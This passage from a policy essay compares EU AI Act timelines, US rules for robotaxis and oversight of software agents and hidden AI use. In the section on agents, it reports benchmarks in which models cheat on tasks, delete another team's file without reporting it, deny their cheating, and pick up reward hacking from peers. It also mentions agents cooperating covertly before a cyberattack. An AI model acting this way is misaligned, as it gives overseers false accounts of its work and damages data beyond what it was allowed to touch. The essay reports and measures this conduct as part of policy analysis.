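Participants did give somewhat different reasons. AI errors were the most common worry about both tasks, but the lack of a human element ranked second for mediation and third for consultation. Some participants thought AI should never replace a judge, which would put the task among the uses the Act bans. Those who believed that AI makes fair recommendations tended to view both uses more favourably. Knowing more about AI, or using it more often, had no clear effect.

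If legislators had copied public distrust into law, Germans should have been warier of mediation. But this is one comparison in one country, made a year after the Act became law. Participants saw both tasks in a single story about a rental dispute, which several considered simple. They might have distinguished more sharply between the tasks if the court had been deciding custody of a child. Kieslich and colleagues also cite a larger German survey of 71 uses of AI, in which people saw deciding legal cases as very risky and of limited benefit to society.

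### How frontier models entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by its intended purpose. This works for a program that ranks CVs, but not for a model that can write poems, contracts or computer viruses, because it has no single purpose.

Governments noticed this problem before ChatGPT was released. The Council's draft of November 2021 dealt with general-purpose systems, at first mainly to clarify that selling one would not by itself bring a company under the law. *Time* later reported that OpenAI told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and European Sources Online dates the Council's position on the whole law to 6 December. The Council wanted to extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but it had negotiated that position over many months, so ChatGPT cannot have been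 the cause.

ChatGPT probably did affect what followed. In June 2023 the European Parliament called for duties on the developers of large general-purpose models. This was a much bigger change than the Council's because it regulated the models themselves, whether or not anyone used them in areas like hiring or policing.

The main resistance came from governments with their own AI companies to protect. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for general-purpose AI models instead of binding rules. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules on models. On 9 December, negotiators reached a deal that kept binding duties for all general-purpose models but reserved the heaviest for those with systemic risk. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) lists the chapter on these models among the changes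 Parliament and the Council made to the original proposal.

A chatbot that anyone could try brought frontier models to politicians' attention, and within about a year the EU had agreed to regulate them. This is the strongest evidence in the Act's history that a visible product can lead lawmakers to regulate the model behind it.

It is weaker evidence about distrust. ChatGPT was one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever, so legislators may have been responding to its popularity. Experts were also warning about AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted a statement in which AI researchers and executives called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Those experts might have persuaded the EU without public pressure, although politicians were probably more willing to listen once they had used a chatbot themselves.

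### Which rules apply in December 2026?

The EU has since changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually known as the digital omnibus. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III were due to start.

| Rules | When they start | Effect of the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | None |
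| Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | No delay |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Four more months for existing image and text generators to mark their output |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | Delayed by 16 months |
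| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Delayed by a year |

The omnibus therefore delayed the rules for hiring, loans and medicine, and left those for frontier models on schedule. The original law already gave models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. When governments approved the changes, the trade publication ComplexDiscovery noted that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, was still due to take up its full role in August 2026.

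The EU's stated reason for the delay was that the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies that follow a standard are legally presumed to comply with the law. According to the Parliament's briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, after the omnibus had passed. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and relies on a code of practice instead. The frontier rules therefore stayed on schedule partly because they did not depend on the missing standards, and the new order of dates is not evidence that legislators had come to see frontier risk as more urgent.

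The omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. With some exceptions, the Office alone now supervises AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. When it inspects such a company, its officials can enter the premises, examine records and ask staff for explanations. These inspections resemble those Toner proposed, but they apply only to premises inside the EU, and the leading frontier developers do most of their research elsewhere.

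### Has the Act slowed anything?

The bans are the strongest support for the second premise. Since February 2025, the EU has banned companies from selling software that reads employees' emotions at work, except for narrow medical and safety uses. Some vendors may have ignored the ban, but law-abiding ones have had to stop selling it.

The Act can have affected hiring and credit only indirectly so far, because the high-risk duties have not started. Employers may have delayed buying software that they expected to need expensive paperwork. But data protection and equality law already applied to them, so it would be hard to tell how much of their caution was due to the Act.

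The delay could even bring some products to market sooner. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the system's deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it makes a significant change to the design. A vendor of CV-ranking software therefore has a reason to launch by November 2027 and then avoid significant changes, though it would have to weigh that against its customers' demands for a better version. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

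*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the omnibus delayed the duties without fixing this. If the burden is as heavy as Raposo thinks, it may slow these uses considerably once the duties start. In 2020 the Commission predicted the opposite, expecting rules to speed up adoption by building trust. Both could happen at once, with large employers gaining confidence and small vendors giving up.

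### Is the Act aimed at the wrong uses?

People worried about catastrophic risk had good reason to criticise the 2021 proposal, which listed many uses of AI but had no chapter on frontier models. That criticism is weaker against the final Act, and the omnibus has weakened it further for now. In December 2026, developers of frontier models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, while the main duties for companies that sell hiring software have not yet begun.

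The balance will change when the high-risk rules start. The Act devotes 44 of its 113 articles to high-risk systems and six to general-purpose models. These counts give some idea of where national regulators, lawyers and standards bodies will spend their time, but they are a crude measure. One article on systemic risk may matter more than ten on paperwork, and a handful of companies need fewer rules than thousands of software vendors.

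The list of high-risk uses does little about catastrophe, but that alone doesn't make it a mistake, because legislators meant it to protect people from unfair rejection and unsafe products. The Act as a whole would be aimed wrongly only if work on Annex III took away from work on frontier models. The omnibus is mild evidence that it doesn't, because the EU postponed the Annex III rules without changing the rules for frontier models.

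The better criticism is the one Toner made of American policy, that rules tied to release can come too late. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, includes a scope clause that applies the Act to developers who place general-purpose models on the EU market. This leaves it unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company keeps for its own staff. The ban on nudification has a similar limit. It stops companies from selling or launching a system that produces nudified images without adequate safeguards, but legislators specified that it should not stop them from developing the technical ability to make such images. This approach suits an app that harms people only once outsiders can use it, but not an agent that is already dangerous in testing.

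## Rules for self-driving cars compared with rules for software agents

In California, a company needs permission even to test a driverless car on a public road, but not to test a hacking agent on a computer that can reach the internet. Both products act without a person controlling each step, so comparing their rules helps show whether the more visible one gets more scrutiny.

The table compares the two sets of rules as of December 2026, mainly in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal agency for car safety.

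| | Driverless cars | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before use | California requires permits, and other states' rules vary | No general licence |
| Reporting failures | Crashes, within five days or monthly | Leaks of personal data, and the gravest incidents at frontier developers |
| Investigation | Federal agencies can demand evidence | No dedicated agency, so outsiders often need an invitation |
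| Recall or suspension | Companies must recall unsafe cars, and states can suspend permits | No equivalent in US law, though the EU can order a general-purpose model off the market |
| Liability | Injury claims, which California makes companies insure against | Mostly contracts and general law |
| Public data | NHTSA publishes crash reports monthly | Whatever developers and outside testers publish |

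### Crash reports and permits

NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, but since 2021 it has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules, which bind 106 named companies. A company must report a crash within five days if its automated system was driving at the time or in the previous 30 seconds and the crash was serious, meaning that someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or a vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes go into monthly reports. The deadline runs from when the company hears about the crash, even if it has not yet verified the account.

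NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year from systems that do all the driving. That figure includes crashes that other drivers caused, and NHTSA doesn't collect the mileage needed to turn it into a crash rate. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that one company may report more crashes than another because its cars drive many more miles.

NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting rules in June 2025. AAMVA (2026), an association of state motor-vehicle officials, objected that a minor crash in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi may now go unreported, even if the robotaxi should have moved out of the way. NHTSA replied that reports of minor scrapes rarely help it find defects.

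California adds its own controls. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and regular service. Companies must show that they could pay $5 million in damages. To charge passengers, they also need permission from the state's utilities commission.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software incorrectly classified this as a side collision, so the car followed the usual procedure of pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

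Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed them video that ended at the first stop and did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information.

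Cruise disputed the DMV's account. A law firm it hired concluded that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but that internet trouble may have prevented some officials from seeing it. The firm also found that staff had not pointed out the dragging, apparently because they expected officials to see it in the video.

Cruise had also left the dragging out of its crash reports to NHTSA. It paid a $1.5 million civil penalty in 2024, and later admitted filing a false report and paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal case. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

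Cruise could not keep the dragging secret for long, because the victim was in hospital and more than one agency was asking questions. NHTSA now wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state ones. That would save companies from filing similar reports twice, but it could also remove some of the overlapping oversight that caught Cruise.

### Waymo's safety record

In one study, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers. The study covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. For the human baseline, they used police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas, and adjusted for minor injury crashes that people never report.

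Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than the baseline predicted, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Both differences were statistically significant. But serious crashes are rare, so the 85% figure is based on only a few and has a wide margin of error.

The study covers too few miles to establish how often Waymo's cars kill people. About 1.2 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.7 deaths over the study's 56.7 million miles. The study also leaves out freeways. Waymo's staff wrote it, although outsiders can check the crashes against the reports filed with NHTSA.

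In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and a driver filmed another trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV had barred the company's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, though California could not require this.

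Waymo also filed two recalls with NHTSA, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police officers directing traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo had already fixed the problem with hand-directed traffic by updating the cars' software, but was still working on the one with closed lanes (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). It had no reports of collisions or injuries from the closed lanes.

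Software updates do not always work. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 for driving past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 because most of the known incidents happened after the date Waymo said its fix was in place. Federal agencies are also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

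These incidents are consistent with the crash study, because a car can be much less likely than a person to injure someone and still make mistakes that few people would make, such as driving through a construction zone. But a record from ordinary streets is not enough to show that the cars are ready for freeways.

### What a year's delay costs

The harm from a delay depends mostly on what happens after it. Suppose each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drives 50,000 miles a year, for a total of about 224 million miles. If human drivers drove those miles instead and caused 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about 2.7 people would die. If the robotaxis would have prevented 80% of those deaths, stopping the whole fleet for a year would lead to about two more deaths.

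The delay leads to many more deaths if it also holds back the industry's growth. Suppose robotaxis would save one life in the first year, two in the second, and three in every later year. If all of this happens a year late, they save none in the first year, then one, two, and three. After four years, they have saved six lives instead of nine. The total loss is three lives, the number they save each year once growth stops.

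Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. The table applies the same reasoning to robotaxis that eventually do 1% or 10% of that driving.

| Delay | Annual miles in the calculation | Lives lost if robotaxis prevent 80% of deaths | Lives lost if they prevent 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's current fleet stops for a year, then carries on as before | 224 million | 2 | 1 |
| All growth comes a year late and levels off at 1% of US driving | 33 billion | 320 | 160 |
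| All growth comes a year late and levels off at 10% | 330 billion | 3,200 | 1,600 |

Halving the safety benefit halves the loss, but moving from the first row to the last multiplies the loss by about 1,500. The loss from a ban therefore depends much more on whether the company can catch up afterwards. A ban in one city may lose very little if the cars go to another city.

The estimates leave out injuries, which are far more common than deaths, and the miles that robotaxis drive empty. They also assume that the cars are equally safe whenever they arrive. A delay does less harm if it gives a company time to fix a fault that would have killed people. It may even do more good than harm if the fault would have led to a scandal that set the industry back by more than a year.

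### What the law asks of an agent

Neither US federal law nor the EU AI Act requires a small firm to get a licence or pass a safety test before giving an agent access to its email, its bank card and the code behind its website. The exception is uses on the Act's high-risk list, and the duties for those uses have not started. Other laws apply to what the agent does, much as they would if an employee did the work. For example, advertising emails need a way to unsubscribe, and breaking into someone else's computer is illegal.

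If the agent emailed customers' personal details to a stranger, the firm might have to report a data breach, generally within 72 hours in the EU. If the agent paid the wrong supplier or deleted the website, the firm would usually not have to tell a regulator. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, not their customers, and the incidents it covers mostly involve death, injury or signs of catastrophic risk.

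A person who loses money because of an agent may still have a legal claim. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A new EU law on defective products explicitly includes software and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers the loss of private data, such as family photographs, but not a purely financial loss.

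Investigators have fewer powers after an incident involving software agents than after a car crash. The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a serious road crash without waiting for the company or Congress. METR could study the July hack of Hugging Face only because OpenAI invited it in. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes members of Congress demanding urgent action to understand the incident.

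### What developers disclose about agents

The law rarely specifies when a software agent must ask before acting, so developers and their customers decide. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Some coding tools asked the user to confirm before they edited files or ran commands. Four browser agents asked before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's Comet browser did not ask for confirmation after a user gave it a task.

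The index had eight entries on safety, testing and social impact for each of 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and outside testing was documented for only three agents. A year earlier, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, had also found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about their safety.

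Companies disclosed least about the agents the public is least likely to notice. About 66% of the safety entries were empty for agents that automate work inside firms, compared with 44% for chat agents. That fits the idea that hidden uses get less scrutiny, but part of the difference arises because frontier developers publish the most about safety and several of them make chat agents.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test the agents, so an empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing. They also left out agents that companies use only internally, so their index covers the research agents that worry people most only if the developer also sells them.

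### Why a cheating rate is not a crash rate

The security company Gray Swan tests agents independently. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test gives each of 20 models the same 25 scenarios, calculates the share of runs in which the model cheated, and averages the results.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, a model that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

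The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain, since Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% has a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%.

A crash rate per mile comes from journeys that people actually took, whereas Gray Swan's researchers wrote scenarios in which cheating was possible. A firm's own tasks might offer fewer chances to cheat, or more, so the firm should not conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat on eight of the next thousand tasks it is given. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a British government test in July that used hacking tasks. All five models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

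Miles are also a standard unit, while an agent's run could be a two-minute errand or a week of programming. Crash statistics distinguish dented bumpers from deaths, but a single cheating rate can count a harmless shortcut the same as deleting a colleague's work.

Cheating is also harder to detect than a crash. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that researchers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni planted loopholes in coding tasks so that an agent's use of one could be detected automatically. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the loopholes that researchers thought of planting.

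One agent's cheating can also lead others to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents, based on six frontier models. Agents rarely cheated on their own, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still did after seeing an AI reviewer reject it.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. At those rates, if half of a company's agents had a cheating neighbour, 23% of its agents would cheat. Testing the same agents one at a time might have found only 2% cheating. Robotaxis can share a software fault, but they don't learn to crash from each other.

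Reports from real use would be more informative, but nobody has to file them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 121 of them severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. The collectors have not verified the complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

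### Why cars got more rules

The risk of physical injury can't fully explain why cars face stricter rules, because some software that injures nobody is also strictly regulated. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A US financial regulator fined Knight $12 million under a 2010 rule that required brokers to have controls on automated orders.

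Existing law seems to explain more of the difference than public distrust does. Financial regulators already supervised brokers when trading became automated, and NHTSA could demand crash reports under powers Congress had given it decades earlier. A person needs a licence to drive, so when cars began to drive themselves, states had an obvious reason to license the company. Nobody needs a licence to send an email or edit a website, and software that does these jobs has not needed one either.

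Driver-assistance systems steer and brake but need an attentive human. They use the same roads as self-driving cars and can cause the same injuries, yet California requires no special permit for them, and NHTSA asks for fewer crash reports. NHTSA says fully automated systems need more oversight because they do all the driving. This fits the licence explanation better than the injury explanation.

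An identifiable victim mattered in the Cruise case, but regulators sometimes act before anyone is hurt. California barred Waymo from freeways over incidents that injured nobody. Those incidents were easy to notice and film because they happened on public roads. A state can also keep a car off its freeways, whereas an agent mostly runs on private computers.

The evidence that distrust caused these rules is weaker. Nevada passed the first state law on driverless cars in 2011 after lobbying by Google, which wanted legal permission to use the roads. Public unease may make regulators quicker to suspend a service. Unease probably matters more where politicians refuse to allow the service at all, as in New York, though drivers who would compete with it also lobbied there.

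If so, much of the difference between the rules for cars and the rules for agents would probably exist even if people trusted both equally. That makes the difference poor evidence that public distrust is aimed at the wrong uses.

### Was the scrutiny of cars a mistake?

A ban that keeps safe self-driving cars off the road for years could lead to many deaths, while NHTSA estimates that crash reporting takes the whole industry 19,208 hours of work a year, or about ten full-time jobs. That estimate includes reports on driver-assistance systems. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work.

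The reports have also helped the industry. Waymo's researchers took their crash counts from the reports the company files with NHTSA. Sceptics would have had less reason to trust a list that Waymo published voluntarily, especially after the Cruise case. The researchers also needed mileage from Waymo and police records of human crashes to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. But without the reports, the best evidence for driverless cars would be much easier to dismiss.

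A similar rule for agents could require companies to report when an agent enters a system without permission, destroys data or spends money that nobody approved. It would need to cover internal tests in which agents reach computers outside the company, just as NHTSA's order covers prototypes on public roads. To avoid the gap in NHTSA's data, companies would also have to report how many tasks their agents attempted and how long those tasks took.

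A five-day reporting deadline would be less useful for software agents than it is for cars. OpenAI disclosed its part in the July hack a day after discovering it, so the deadline would have changed nothing. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months, and a company can't report what it doesn't know about. Companies usually learn of a car crash from a victim, a witness or a damaged vehicle. For agents, the law would also have to make companies search their own records.

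## Whether contested uses stop or move out of sight

Drivers can see whether Waymo's cars have left a California freeway. It is much harder to tell whether an employer has stopped ranking job applicants by computer or has only stopped mentioning it. The mismatch claim's fourth premise is that slowing visible uses does not slow low-visibility ones. If blocked uses tend to continue out of sight, slowing visible uses could even increase the number of low-visibility ones.

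### What counts as displacement

Displacement requires that opposition blocks an AI use or makes it harder, that AI continues to do the same job, and that outsiders are less able to notice it than before. A bank that drops its loan-scoring program and has staff read the applications has not displaced the use. A company that openly takes its product to a state that welcomes it has not done so either, because people there can see it just as well.

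A use can go out of sight in four main ways:

- An organisation relabels a tool as advisory. The software still ranks the applicants, but the employer describes the ranking as one input among many.
- It moves the tool to a back office or a contractor, as the imaginary hospital did with its scans.
- It moves the work to another jurisdiction, where the rules are weaker and fewer people are watching.
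- Individual users conceal it. An employee whose manager forbids chatbots uses one on her own phone.

### When hiding a use makes things worse

Suppose a blocked use carried 100 units of risk. If a share *d* of the use reappears out of sight, and the hidden use is *k* times as risky per unit of use, it carries 100 × *d* × *k* units of risk. Total risk therefore falls only if *d* × *k* is below 1.

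For example, if 60% of the blocked use reappears and is twice as risky, it carries 120% of the blocked use's original risk. The block has therefore increased total risk by 20% of that original risk. The table shows the change for other values, also as a share of the original risk.

| Share that reappears (*d*) | Equally risky (*k* = 1) | Twice as risky (*k* = 2) | Four times as risky (*k* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
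| 10% | −90% | −80% | −60% |
| 30% | −70% | −40% | +20% |
| 60% | −40% | +20% | +140% |
| 90% | −10% | +80% | +260% |

Hidden use may be riskier because nobody outside can spot a mistake or complain about it. But *k* can also be below 1, for instance if a contractor is more careful than the hospital it works for.

The people who carry on after a ban may also have been the most reckless before it. Suppose ten hospitals use the same diagnostic program, and one is so careless that it accounts for half the risk. If only the other nine obey a ban, 10% of the use remains, but so does half the risk. In the rule's terms, *k* is already 5, before counting any risk added by hiding the program.

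The rule leaves out the benefits of a use, some of which remain if the use continues. It also leaves out changes over time, so it doesn't count any new users a ban discourages or any better product it pushes a vendor to build. Like the earlier example of slowing visible uses, it assumes that risk is proportional to use.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and sex bias, publish the results, and notify applicants. The law does not ban tools that do badly in the audit, but it penalizes employers for using a tool without one, which gives them a reason to argue that their tools fall outside the law.

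Employers can find it easy to avoid being covered by the law. It applies to software that replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 50% of the weight, the interview 30% and the CV 20% is covered. If it changes those weights to 40%, 40% and 20%, it is not, even though the same software still scores the same people. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered".

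Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find only five companies that had published audits (*NYC AI Audit Law*). *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a larger search that autumn, in which 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Most of the employers were ones that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

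The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't count. They called this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Some employers seem to have hidden the audit instead of the tool. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish them. US regulators treat a ratio below 80% between one group's selection rate and the most successful group's as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80%, although auditors said many tools on the market have ratios that low. Publishing a bad ratio may help a rejected applicant sue the employer, while the city's fine is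 at most $1,500 per violation per day.

The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 in their review of the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence of compliance because applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists, and only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place. The comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State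 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The city has a similar problem with its own software. City & State New York (2026) reported in August on another state audit, which found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its annual list, published in March, included a record number of tools. That could mean agencies were using more AI or reporting more of it.

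This shows that employers can easily take a hiring tool out of sight, but not how many have done so. Nobody counted the tools before the law took effect, so there is no way to calculate *d*. The hidden tools may be only slightly riskier than the audited ones, since an employer can keep using a tool that fails its audit. An employer that gives interviews more weight to escape the law may have made its hiring fairer.

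The law did stop at least one use. One company told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York City jobs. If it was already using them elsewhere before the law, the law did not push that use to other places.

### Police who borrow a face search

San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. In May 2024 The Washington Post, citing police documents, reported that officers there and in Austin, Texas, which has a similar ban, had repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run suspects' photographs through their systems. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* reports at least five searches for San Francisco, none of which succeeded, and 13 requests from Austin. A regional intelligence centre and the police in nearby Daly City ran San Francisco's searches. Chesa Boudin, the city's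 former district attorney, said police were using the technology without saying so.

This is displacement in the strict sense, because the same officers got the same kind of search for the same purpose through another agency. It was also foreseeable. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) had examined 17 bans three years earlier.

But five searches in about five years is few. Suppose that San Francisco's police would have run 100 searches in that time without the ban, which seems low for a large city. Then only 5% of the use reappeared, and each borrowed search would have to be more than 20 times as risky as an ordinary one for the ban to do more harm than good. The five are only the searches that reporters could find in documents, though. If officers made another 50 requests by telephone and never recorded them, 55% of the use reappeared, and the ban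 would do more harm than good if borrowed searches were more than about 1.8 times as risky.

### Workers who keep quiet

People have a reason to hide their use of AI, because admitting it makes others trust them less. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested this for work ranging from routine communication to art, and for people including supervisors, subordinates and professors. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that their 13 experiments had more than 5,000 participants and gave consistent results. Datbot's *AI transparency with customers* puts the loss of trust at 18% among investors who learned that AI had helped make a company's advertisement, and 20% among clients of a graphic designer. Even participants who often used AI trusted people less when they disclosed using it.

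People who disclose that they used AI lose trust, even though most people say they want to be told about it, at least in their medical care. Hiding it is risky, however. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* reports that people lose even more trust when somebody else exposes them. If disclosure lowers a client's trust in a designer by 20% and exposure would lower it by 30% (an invented figure), the designer loses less trust on average by hiding AI use as long as the chance of exposure is below two in three. A rule that everyone must disclose would help only if it made exposure likely.

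Schilke and Reimann do not know whether the loss of trust from disclosing AI use will fade as AI becomes more common. It may also depend on what people disclose. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with news articles, varied how much detail readers got about the use of AI and found that not every disclosure lowered trust.

Those experiments measured how audiences react, not what workers do. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 57% of workers who used AI at work said they had hidden it at some point, either by presenting its output as their own or by avoiding saying that they had used it. The survey covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. The 57% includes people who had hidden their use only rarely, but it may still be too low, because people tend to under-report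 behaviour that looks bad, even in an anonymous survey.

Concealment can make AI use riskier. About half of these workers had uploaded company information, such as sales figures or customer details, to a public AI tool. The survey found such behaviour among 67% of AI users whose employers banned generative AI, 56% of those whose employers had a policy guiding its use, and 33% of those whose employers had no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG infer that bans may be ineffective.

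The percentages don't establish that. One of the behaviours counted was using AI in ways that broke the employer's rules, which is harder without an AI policy. The survey also asked only people who still used AI, so a ban could raise the rate of misuse while reducing the number of people who misuse it. Suppose 600 of a firm's 1,000 workers use AI when there is no policy, and 33% of them misuse it, which is 198 people. If a ban cuts the number of users to 200, and 67% of them misuse it, that is 134 people.

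Some workers do obey their employers' restrictions on AI. Of the 27% who never deliberately used AI at work, 14% (about 4% of all workers) said their employer did not approve or allow it, and 12% (about 3% of all workers) said they did not trust it. Far more said AI was no use for their jobs.

It is also unclear how much of the hiding is due to distrust of AI. An employer may ban chatbots to protect trade secrets, and a worker may keep quiet because she doesn't want her boss to know how quickly she finishes.

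### Utah's open trial of AI prescribing

Utah has let a contested medical use of AI go ahead openly, under conditions anyone can read. In January 2026 the state announced that software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company followed a contract that included safety and privacy protections.

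At first a doctor checks every prescription renewal. Later the software can send renewals straight to a pharmacist, while doctors check a sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the state publishes the contracts, including the lists of permitted drugs and the figures companies must report each month. The state allows no controlled substances, and every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name.

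Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing about 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. The first doctor to check the 72 disagreed with six or seven. A second doctor reviewed those and agreed that about two should not have been renewed on the information the software had gathered. Of the 28 referrals, doctors thought about nine were overly cautious. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

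The openness had limits. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied by defending the safeguards and promising to involve the board more. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wanted the trial halted.

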